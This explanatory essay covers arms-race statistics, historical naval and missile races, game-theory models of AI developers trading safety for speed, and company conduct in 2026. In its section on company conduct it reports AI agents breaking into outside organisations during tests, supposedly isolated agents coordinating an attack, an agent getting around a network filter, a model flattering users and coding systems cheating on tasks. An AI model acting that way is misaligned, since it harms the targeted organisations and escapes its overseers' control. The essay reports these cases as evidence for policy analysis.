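### Do disputes end in war more often after an arms race?

The equations cannot show whether arms races cause wars, so political scientists have turned to past disputes in which states threatened or used force. They count how often disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war and compare that with how often other disputes did. Miller (2025), in *simple tests for arms races war*, sets out the main results and adds his own count.

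| Study | Wars after a mutual build-up | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller (2025) | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Michael Wallace's result was very strong, but other researchers soon found problems with it. He had measured how fast each state was expanding its forces before a dispute and multiplied the two rates. A one-sided build-up can score highly on this index, since rates of 50% and 2% give the same product as two rates of 10%, though only the second pair looks like a race. He had also split the world wars into many pairs of countries, so a few huge wars supplied most of his evidence. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was already under way.

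Paul Diehl tried to replicate the study using disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He changed the coding and the index, and most of the effect disappeared. Wars were still about twice as common after a build-up, but only 13 disputes followed one, so the difference could easily have been chance.

Susan Sample then tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. She found a positive relationship between arms races and war in every combination, and it remained when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. Her figures in the table use Diehl's index with a larger set of disputes. If arms races had made no difference, about six of the 53 disputes that followed one should have ended in war, but 14 did. Chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in 10,000.

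Miller used newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals and counted a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people died. His rates were close to Sample's. He wrote the analysis for teaching and warns that he is still adjusting his measure of build-ups, so it adds only modest support. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, pointed out that most of the earlier studies covered almost only major powers, and that smaller states might behave differently. This limit matters less for a contest between the United States and China.

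The later figures suggest that a dispute is two to four times as likely to become a war if an arms race came first. But about three quarters of the disputes that follow an arms race do not become wars, and in Miller's data nine in ten wars began without an arms race.

### Why the correlation is hard to read

States arm when they expect to fight. If two countries claim the same province and think war is likely, both will buy weapons, and they may then go to war over the province. In that case, the arms race would be a warning sign of the war rather than its cause.

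An invented example shows that Sample and Miller's figures could arise even if arms races caused no wars. Suppose there are 500 disputes, and arming has no effect on whether they end in war. In 100 of them the countries are bitter enemies, and 30% of these end in war. The other 400 are minor, and 5% end in war. Bitter enemies arm more often, so suppose an arms race comes before 40 of the bitter disputes and 20 of the minor ones. Wars then follow 13 of the 60 disputes with an arms race, or 22%, and 37 of the other 440, or 8%. These are almost exactly the rates that Sample and Miller found.

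In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample by asking researchers to find out whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. In the invented example, it is spurious. The link would be direct if having more weapons made leaders readier to use them in a dispute. It would be indirect if the arms race first damaged relations or strengthened hawkish politicians, who later refused to compromise.

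Arming could plausibly add to the danger of war. *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (Sample 1998) argues that leaders who share a hard-headed view of power politics read a rival's build-up as a threat and make different choices in a dispute because of it. Miller, who trained in a tradition that sees wars as the product of successive steps, adds that each hostile move strengthens hardliners and makes a peaceful settlement harder to reach. He also asks, fairly, why two states would be arming against each other if things were going well, but this point supports the umbrella explanation as much as his own. Arms races probably do raise the risk of war in some disputes, though we can't tell from the figures by how much.

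### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Britain responded, and in 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete. This erased part of Britain's own lead, since both countries had to start again with the new type. In 1909 a scare about German shipbuilding led the British government to order eight new battleships instead of the four it had first planned.

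Each side could explain its fleet as defensive. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, said that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas for the British "no naval victory could bring us any nearer to Berlin". Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did intend its navy as an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked how easily their navy could seize German colonies and stop German trade, which meant Britain could threaten both in any quarrel.

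The naval race helped make enemies of Britain and Germany, which had few direct conflicts of interest, and it gave Britain a reason to settle its differences with France and Russia. The case that it caused the First World War is much weaker. By 1912 Germany was moving money back to its army, and Britain had kept its lead at sea. The crisis of 1914 began in the Balkans and spread through the armies' war plans. When war came, submarines, mines and coastal guns made it unattractive to attack a fleet in port, so both navies prepared to defend themselves. Jervis notes that the navies were not under the pressure to strike first that hurried the armies into action.

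A less famous arms race therefore made the final crisis of 1914 so hard to stop. If AI follows the same pattern, competition over the largest models could damage relations for years, while the immediate danger comes from a narrower system that gives an advantage to whoever acts first.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, many Americans concluded that the Soviets were also far ahead in long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the idea by boasting about how many missiles Soviet factories could make. John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in his 1960 presidential campaign. In 1961 photographs from American spy satellites showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles able to reach the United States, which had more long-range missiles of its own.

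The discovery did not end the build-up that the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had helped to produce. The United States went on to deploy about 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, which was in fact behind, placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference, and then built a large long-range force of its own.

In Richardson's model, a country responds to what it believes its rival has. In the mild case, both stocks settle at 2. If one country then wrongly believes that the other has 6, its own stock starts growing at a rate of 3 − 2 + 1, or 2, and the rival responds to a real increase. Satellites eventually corrected the missile estimates. Nobody can count AI capabilities that way, so a mistaken belief in an AI gap might last much longer.

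The nuclear arms race peaked at more than 60,000 warheads and ended without a war between the superpowers. The Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race* (1987), which reprints a 1958 study by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, names three ways for an arms race to end: war, arms control or petering out. The nuclear race ended through a mix of the last two, as treaties reduced the arsenals and the Soviet Union then collapsed.

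Jervis attributes much of the restraint to second-strike capability. Once each side could retaliate after any attack, neither gained by striking first, and neither had a purely military reason to match every missile the other built. Both kept building anyway, because some officials feared that having fewer missiles would look weak and others thought extra ones would matter in a limited nuclear war. The early years were less secure because bombers and missiles were vulnerable on the ground. Jervis says the 1950s would have been more hazardous if decision makers had understood how dangerous their position was.

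### When arming keeps the peace

The Cold War is the best modern example of the ancient advice "If you want peace, prepare for war." If neither side can expect to win without intolerable losses, neither has much reason to attack. Miller finds the slogan laughably simplistic, though he grants that it has a certain logic. He also notes that Wallace's critics mostly showed that Wallace had exaggerated the danger of arms races, not that arms races bring peace.

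The statistics are a poor test of this view because they cover only cases where a dispute began, so they miss those where a country's arms frightened a rival out of starting one. The long nuclear peace is also hard to interpret, because memories of the Second World War may have restrained both superpowers, and the Soviet Union had already gained much of what it wanted in Europe. The peace also had limits. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, finds that when a pair of nuclear-armed states moves from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one, the probability of a militarised dispute between them rises by 950%. This association comes from a small number of countries, but it fits the suspicion that states feel freer to fight over lesser matters when they expect nobody to use nuclear weapons.

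The 1930s provide the strongest argument against restraint. Britain and France thought better diplomacy could have prevented the First World War, and they expected defence to keep its advantage over attack. They took care not to provoke Germany with their own arms. Jervis points out that both sides could have felt secure behind their fortifications if Germany had been content with its borders. Hitler was not content with them, and he looked for ways around the defences. Earlier rearmament might have deterred him, or at least made him easier to stop.

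Arming is most likely to keep the peace when a rival wants to take something and would attack if it expected an easy win. It is most likely to raise the risk of war when both states mainly want to keep what they have, but their weapons give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Governments seldom know which kind of rival they face. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that it is hard for a state to prove that it is peaceful. Even when defence has the advantage, all states buy defensive forces whatever they intend, so buying them doesn't reveal a state's motives. He concludes that states can show their motives without endangering themselves only if offence and defence can be told apart and neither has the advantage.

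A government that cannot tell whether its rival is aggressive or peaceful can still choose weapons that suit either case. A missile submarine that nobody can find deters an aggressor, and it does little to frighten a peaceful rival if it cannot destroy that rival's own submarines. The nearest equivalents in AI are probably systems that protect networks, power grids and nuclear command posts. A lead in general-purpose models is much less certain to deter. A rival has to know about a capability to fear it, and some of the most useful capabilities, such as knowledge of an unrepaired flaw in the rival's software, lose their value once the rival finds out.

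## Why competitors give up safety for speed

An AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm the developers, their rivals and people in countries that never joined the race, whereas a badly built battleship endangers mainly its own crew. All the competitors therefore have a reason to want AI built carefully. But careful testing takes time, and a rival can use that time to get ahead. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built models of when competitors will give up safety for speed, and the conduct of AI companies in 2026 is a first rough test of these models.

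### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

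A team values its own successful AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's successful AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of its nearest challenger by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the challenger can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*, and the challenger values that success at 1 − *e*. Staying behind is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*), and the challenger overtakes when

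*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*)

This simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the challenger, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least as large as *e*. Armstrong and his co-authors state the same result.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise safety to 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. The challenger then has nothing to gain by overtaking. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, which gives it a 30% chance of an outcome worth 1. Staying behind gives it a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, so its expected payoff is 0.3 either way.

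The challenger never wins this race, but the leader still takes risks because it has to move fast enough to make overtaking unattractive. More competitors increase the risk because the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer in capability. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

### What the teams know about one another

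Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take fewer risks when they know less. They compared teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that don't know even their own. A laboratory could be in the last position if it knows how many chips and researchers it has but not how hard the problem is. The table applies their formulas to two teams. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *μ*, so a larger *μ* means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

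| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% risk of disaster | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting a particular corner would change the result, so it has less reason to cut it. A leader that sees a rival just behind knows that cutting the corner would change the result. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the large risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how hostile they are to each other and how much skill matters.

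This seems to conflict with Sarah Kreps's essay in the Perry World House collection. She argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which governments cannot tell what their rivals have and assume the worst. She would therefore prefer fast development with enough openness for rivals to follow one another's test results and use of computing power. But Kreps is mainly worried about governments stumbling into war, while Armstrong and his co-authors are worried about a developer rushing. Openness could reduce the risk of war but also make a rushed system more likely.

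### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. A government would be tempted to race even with good evidence that its rival was holding back, so cooperation requires a change in the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other does, but defects if it expects the other to defect. Good evidence that the rival is holding back may then be enough to keep a government from racing.

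*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that the same race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a game in which each country prefers the baseline pace as long as the other keeps to it. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country arrives first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c* for dangers such as loss of control or new weapons in the wrong hands.

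Let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be one quarter. The expected payoffs then depend on *c* as follows.

| | Small shared danger (*c* = 1) | Larger shared danger (*c* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for its rival | 5 for that country, 1 for its rival |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When *c* is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by accelerating whether its rival holds back (7 instead of 6) or accelerates (5 instead of 3). When *c* is 3, they face a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Each country then does better to hold back if its rival holds back (6 instead of 5), but to accelerate if its rival accelerates (3 instead of 1). The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma where *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 in this example.

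The model assumes that the whole danger arrives as soon as one country accelerates. Holding back while a rival races therefore makes nobody safer, so a country would join the race even if *c* were a thousand. Abraham and her co-authors acknowledge that two countries accelerating might be more dangerous than one. If so, a government that was frightened enough might hold back whatever its rival did.

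They also let the countries choose again in each round, with a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in that round. Until it does, both countries earn something from ordinary progress. If AGI is probably far off, these earnings matter more than the final prize, which can make restraint worthwhile even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country must pick one pace and keep to it, with the numbers above and *c* = 1. Holding back then has to earn only about 0.11 more per round than accelerating if *p* is 0.9, but 1 more if *p* is 0.5. Leaders who believe AGI is close will therefore find restraint harder, whether or not they are right.

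Countries that can change pace can also each threaten to speed up permanently if the other ever speeds up. The threat works only if both do better by holding back than by racing together, and if each can tell when the other has sped up.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single-round game between the United States and China. In this game, each country does best by sabotaging the other, though both would grow fastest if they cooperated. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds catastrophic risks that build up over time.

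### When losing control is worse than losing the race

In Armstrong's model, a disaster can be worse than a rival's victory but never worse than total defeat, because a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory and a disaster equally bad. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit in a preprint where two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make it as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still get there first, but is less likely to if the other races. The states' choices depend on four quantities.

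- **The capability gap** is how far the front-runner is ahead of the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage** runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence** uses the value of a safe victory as its unit. A cost of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as far below a total defeat as a safe victory is above it.
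- **Technological uncertainty** is how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence, and so how much luck there is in the race.

Depending on these quantities, the states end up in one of four situations. In "safe harmony", each state pauses whatever the other does. In "trust", each pauses if the other does. In "subversion", the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. In "preemption", both race.

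Roussel and his co-authors use 0.1 as their low value for uncertainty. At that value, with two evenly matched states and a winner's advantage of 1, their formulas give preemption if the harm from losing control is below about 1.6, trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and safe harmony above that. A government would pause alone if it thought extinction would be ten times as bad as total defeat, but would race if it saw little difference between them.

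These thresholds assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, none of which produced 15% itself. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while typical estimates for extinction are around 5%. If the risk were 5%, the change from preemption to trust would come at about 2.9 under the formulas instead of 1.6, so governments would need to fear losing control more, but not vastly more.

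Roussel and his co-authors think the world may be closer to a stable pause than people assume, because fear of losing control is growing. Much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. Polls and statements by scientists show what the public and researchers fear, but they are weaker evidence about the few officials whose estimates would decide the matter.

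### Slowing down while the race continues

Competitors decide only once in all these models except the repeated game. Real developers can slow down and later speed up again, so Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge, which includes the readiness of institutions and research on controlling AI, advances at a steady rate that the firms cannot change. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows as the gap widens.

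Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, and by 10% if both advanced only as fast as safety research. Both would be better off at the slower pace if racing brought a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year, but they might race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels either outcome can last, much as in a trust dilemma. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but firms may still race even when safety research moves almost as fast as they do.

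In this account, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader develops its AI a chosen amount beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The system remains risky during the pause because it is already too powerful for existing safety methods.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a company could break an understanding to hold back and build a lead before its rival noticed. Cheating becomes more tempting as this delay grows. Armstrong's finding that ignorance is safer is consistent with this, because the teams in his model choose only once and cannot punish cheating, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them more reason to cut safety. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to cheating, but they need information to do so. Openness is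 therefore most useful to competitors who already have some understanding to enforce.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits. If their managers also cared about the harm to everyone else, restraint would be easier. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, though governments have aims other than profit.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

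Armstrong's formula partly supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a country well ahead can give up some of its lead to improve safety. With enmity at 1, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the risk of disaster from 70% to 40%, and a lead of 1 removes it.

The formula treats the lead and the enmity as fixed, but a country's efforts to get ahead can change both. Suppose the United States tightens chip controls and widens its lead from 0.3 to 0.4, but the controls raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5, so the risk rises from 40% to 50% despite the larger lead. The rival may also respond by working harder, as China has on its own chips, and close part of the gap.

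The laggard may take more risks too. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner near the end of a race. A runner who is hopelessly far behind gives up, but one who is a little closer may see that cutting a corner is the only way to win. They find that a clear lead is safer than a close race if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is very weak. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly capable, the shared risk falls as the laggard catches up.

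Roussel's formulas allow a rough comparison between a level race and one with a leader. Suppose two states have a winner's advantage of 1 and both put the harm from losing control at 2. If they are level, they are in a trust dilemma, and the risk of catastrophe is zero if both pause and 15% if both race. If one has a lead of 0.2, its chance of winning at equal effort rises from 50% to 88%. The leader then pauses, but the other state races, wins about 38% of the time and brings the risk to about 6%.

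In this example, a lead is better than a close race between states that distrust each other, but worse than a close race between states that both hold back. The case for seeking a lead is therefore stronger if Washington and Beijing could never trust each other. It also holds only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety, because a government that keeps racing to get further ahead gains no safety from it.

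Stafford and his co-authors find that making a technology a little safer can also sometimes raise the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy more powerful versions sooner, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Large safety improvements do not have this problem. Surprisingly, the effect is stronger between moderate rivals than between bitter ones.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

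A developer might hurry because it wants to beat its rivals, or because it will suffer only part of any harm it causes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two reasons. In Gan's model, three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. The period that matters begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

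If the laboratories race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets the same pace for all of them in their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Removing the contest for commercial leadership, while each laboratory still ignores most of the harm it might do to the others, closes more than 90% of that gap. The contest's share of the gap depends on whether it is removed before or after this disregard for harm to others. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe from racing starts at 25%.

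These percentages depend on strong assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the figures illustrative. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then sets their eagerness for the prize at the level that would lead them to do so. Gan therefore attributes to the contest any hurry that the model's other motives don't explain, even if managers are actually hurrying because they think the danger is small. The method doesn't work if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%.

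Gan's results on policy are more useful than the exact shares. In the model, when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less, so one company's pledge achieves much less than a rule for all. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, so in the model each laboratory would gain as much from hurrying as before. Even if all of them had to spend a quarter of their computing power on safety, rather than the 5% Gan assumes, racing would carry a 54% risk.

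If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and the race would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and Gan notes that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### People in a laboratory race

The models assume that competitors calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved when they were paired and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five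 chance of ending after each further round.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but unsafe choices were about equally common in both groups. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, using data from 338 people. The clearest was imitation. In their fullest analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one, with the other factors at their baseline. People also tended to play more safely when ahead and less safely when behind, but this result was barely statistically significant when the analysis included each player's first move, and not significant otherwise.

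The paper's title is therefore based on its weaker finding, and both patterns came from exploratory analysis, so another experiment should test them. The game also endangered only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. Still, the imitation fits a trust dilemma fairly well. People who copy an opponent's unsafe choices may also copy safe ones, and players were more likely to switch to safety when their opponent chose it.

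### What AI companies have done

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the Perry World House collection that companies were already cutting corners by 2025. Outside testers once had months with some new models, but by then they often had days or weeks. Companies may have become faster at testing with practice, which could explain part of the change, but Brundage says that if testing had improved, they should also have fixed more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and widely available coding systems cheated on the problems they were given.

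He also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each reserved the right, in their published safety policies, to relax safeguards if rivals did. This is better evidence than the shorter tests because the companies themselves made their caution depend on their rivals.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the rewritten policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong's model predicts almost exactly this, since a leader with a smaller lead must give up more safety to stay ahead. Dario Amodei's call in September for a joint slowdown can be consistent with dropping the pledge, because in either dilemma a company can refuse to slow down alone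 and still want everyone to slow down.

The incidents of 2026 are harder to interpret. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

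These incidents are consistent with the theory's prediction that hurried companies will have more accidents, but an engineer can also misconfigure a test without being in a hurry. To attribute the incidents to the race, we would need evidence that someone skipped or shortened a check to save time, or that companies under less pressure ran similar tests with fewer accidents.

Both companies then slowed some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that was preparing its latest models for release, and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to external hacking tests and a several-week pause in some riskier training.

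On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

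While OpenAI held back, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. Neither a simple prisoner's dilemma nor Abraham's trust dilemma predicts that a company will hold back while its competitors advance. The models by Roussel and by Fudenberg and Koh do allow a leader to pause while a follower races, but OpenAI had no clear lead. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026), from a firm that ranks AI models, placed OpenAI and Anthropic level in early September.

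A simpler explanation is that an accident can hurt the company responsible long before it threatens anyone's survival. Most of the models include only a single disaster that harms all the competitors. A company whose agents break into other firms also has to deal with angry customers, possible lawsuits and the government. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI could have had selfish reasons to pause even if its managers gave no thought to catastrophe.

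If so, liability and public investigations can slow a company without any agreement among rivals. They would do less to restrain a secret government project, which has no customers to lose and can hide its accidents. The pauses of 2026 are also too short to show how much restraint a company can bear. A harder test would be a company withholding its best model for a year while a rival took its customers.

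## Whether the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the others

Every model of the race requires a figure for how much better winning is than losing. The worked examples from Roussel's model used the highest possible value, at which the winner takes everything. If the first superintelligence would give its owner an advantage for only a few years, governments have much less reason to race for it and less reason to fear a rival who builds it first.

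A decisive advantage has to hold against all rivals and keep them from catching up. No country has ever had that much power. It would be enough, for instance, to make Russia give up its nuclear weapons and then stop it from building new ones.

People sometimes use the phrase for much smaller advantages. OpenAI had a lead over Google when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, but Google was a serious competitor again within about a year and a half. The United States has had the world's largest economy for more than a century, but this has not enabled it to disarm North Korea. (The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that even economic primacy goes to the country that adopts a technology widely, not to the one that invents it.) Drones gave Azerbaijan a regional military edge that helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but did not give it power over countries outside the Caucasus.

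### The case for dominance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether one project could dominate depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish the transition before any other starts it, even if the runner-up is only a few months behind. If it takes decades, several projects will be going through the transition at once, and none is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate. Bostrom thought a slow transition the least likely, so he took the prospect of a single dominant power seriously. In a 2017 article, he noted that publishing code and research could make the race closer.

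In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts that billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally lopsided war, and that a few months might be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion.

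He proposes that Washington offer China a deal, rather than try to conquer it, once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He doubts that a treaty could work any earlier, because each side would be too tempted to break it and race ahead.

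Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, so he has a financial stake in part of his forecast. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds Aschenbrenner's date-specific predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The argument for dominance depends on Aschenbrenner being right about all three.

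In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies, rather than a single country, get ahead in AI, use it to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported the coalition. Amodei and the RAND Corporation call this strategy the "entente", according to the physicist Max Tegmark. Amodei hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", which AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) explains as a permanent version of the position the United States and its allies held after the Soviet Union fell.

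Amodei's later statements are more guarded. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, he wrote that keeping chips from China could leave the United States and its allies as the only AI powers for a time, but that it was unclear whether this would last. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) still warns of a "runaway advantage" for whoever first uses AI to build better AI, and adds that democracies might use AI against their own people. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) asks for a lead of 12 to 24 months, a much more modest aim than an "eternal 1991", and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to hold back.

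All these arguments depend on six conditions. AI has to speed up its own progress, and a lead of months has to become a lead of years. The leader has to turn its lead into usable weapons in time, and its rivals must be unable to copy, steal or rediscover what it knows. The leader also has to be able to prevent nuclear retaliation and be willing to use its advantage. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all six together about a 26% chance. The 80% is invented to illustrate how a person can think each condition likely and still think dominance unlikely.

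### From a lead of months to a lead of years

AI already speeds up AI research somewhat, and METR estimated a speedup of about twofold at Anthropic. Nobody knows how far this will go. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose critique Rendall and colleagues rank among the strongest, argues that good ideas get harder to find and that the slowest part of the research delays the rest. For example, a model can write an experiment's code in minutes, but the chips can then take a month to run it.

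If AI greatly speeds up research, the leading country can get much further ahead technologically while its lead in time stays the same. Suppose two countries are on the same path, one six months behind the other. When the leader's AI can do the research, its progress becomes ten times as fast, so over the next six months it makes as much progress as it would once have made in five years. Then the follower reaches the same point and speeds up too. The leader is now five years of ordinary progress ahead, but still only six months ahead on the calendar. If research merely doubled in speed, the leader would be one year of ordinary progress ahead.

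The larger gap lasts only as long as the rapid progress does. Once the leader slows down, because the remaining discoveries are hard or its factories can't keep up, the follower closes most of the gap within months. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. On that timetable, a rival six months behind would be halfway from AGI to superintelligence when the leader got there. By Bostrom's reasoning, a transition of that length could still produce one dominant power, though only a short enough one would make that nearly certain.

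For the lead to grow in months or years as well, something has to hold the follower back. Anthropic thinks a shortage of chips would do this. A laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments and find methods that get more out of each chip. As models take over more of the research, the number of chips would increasingly determine how many AI researchers a laboratory can run.

### From discoveries to weapons

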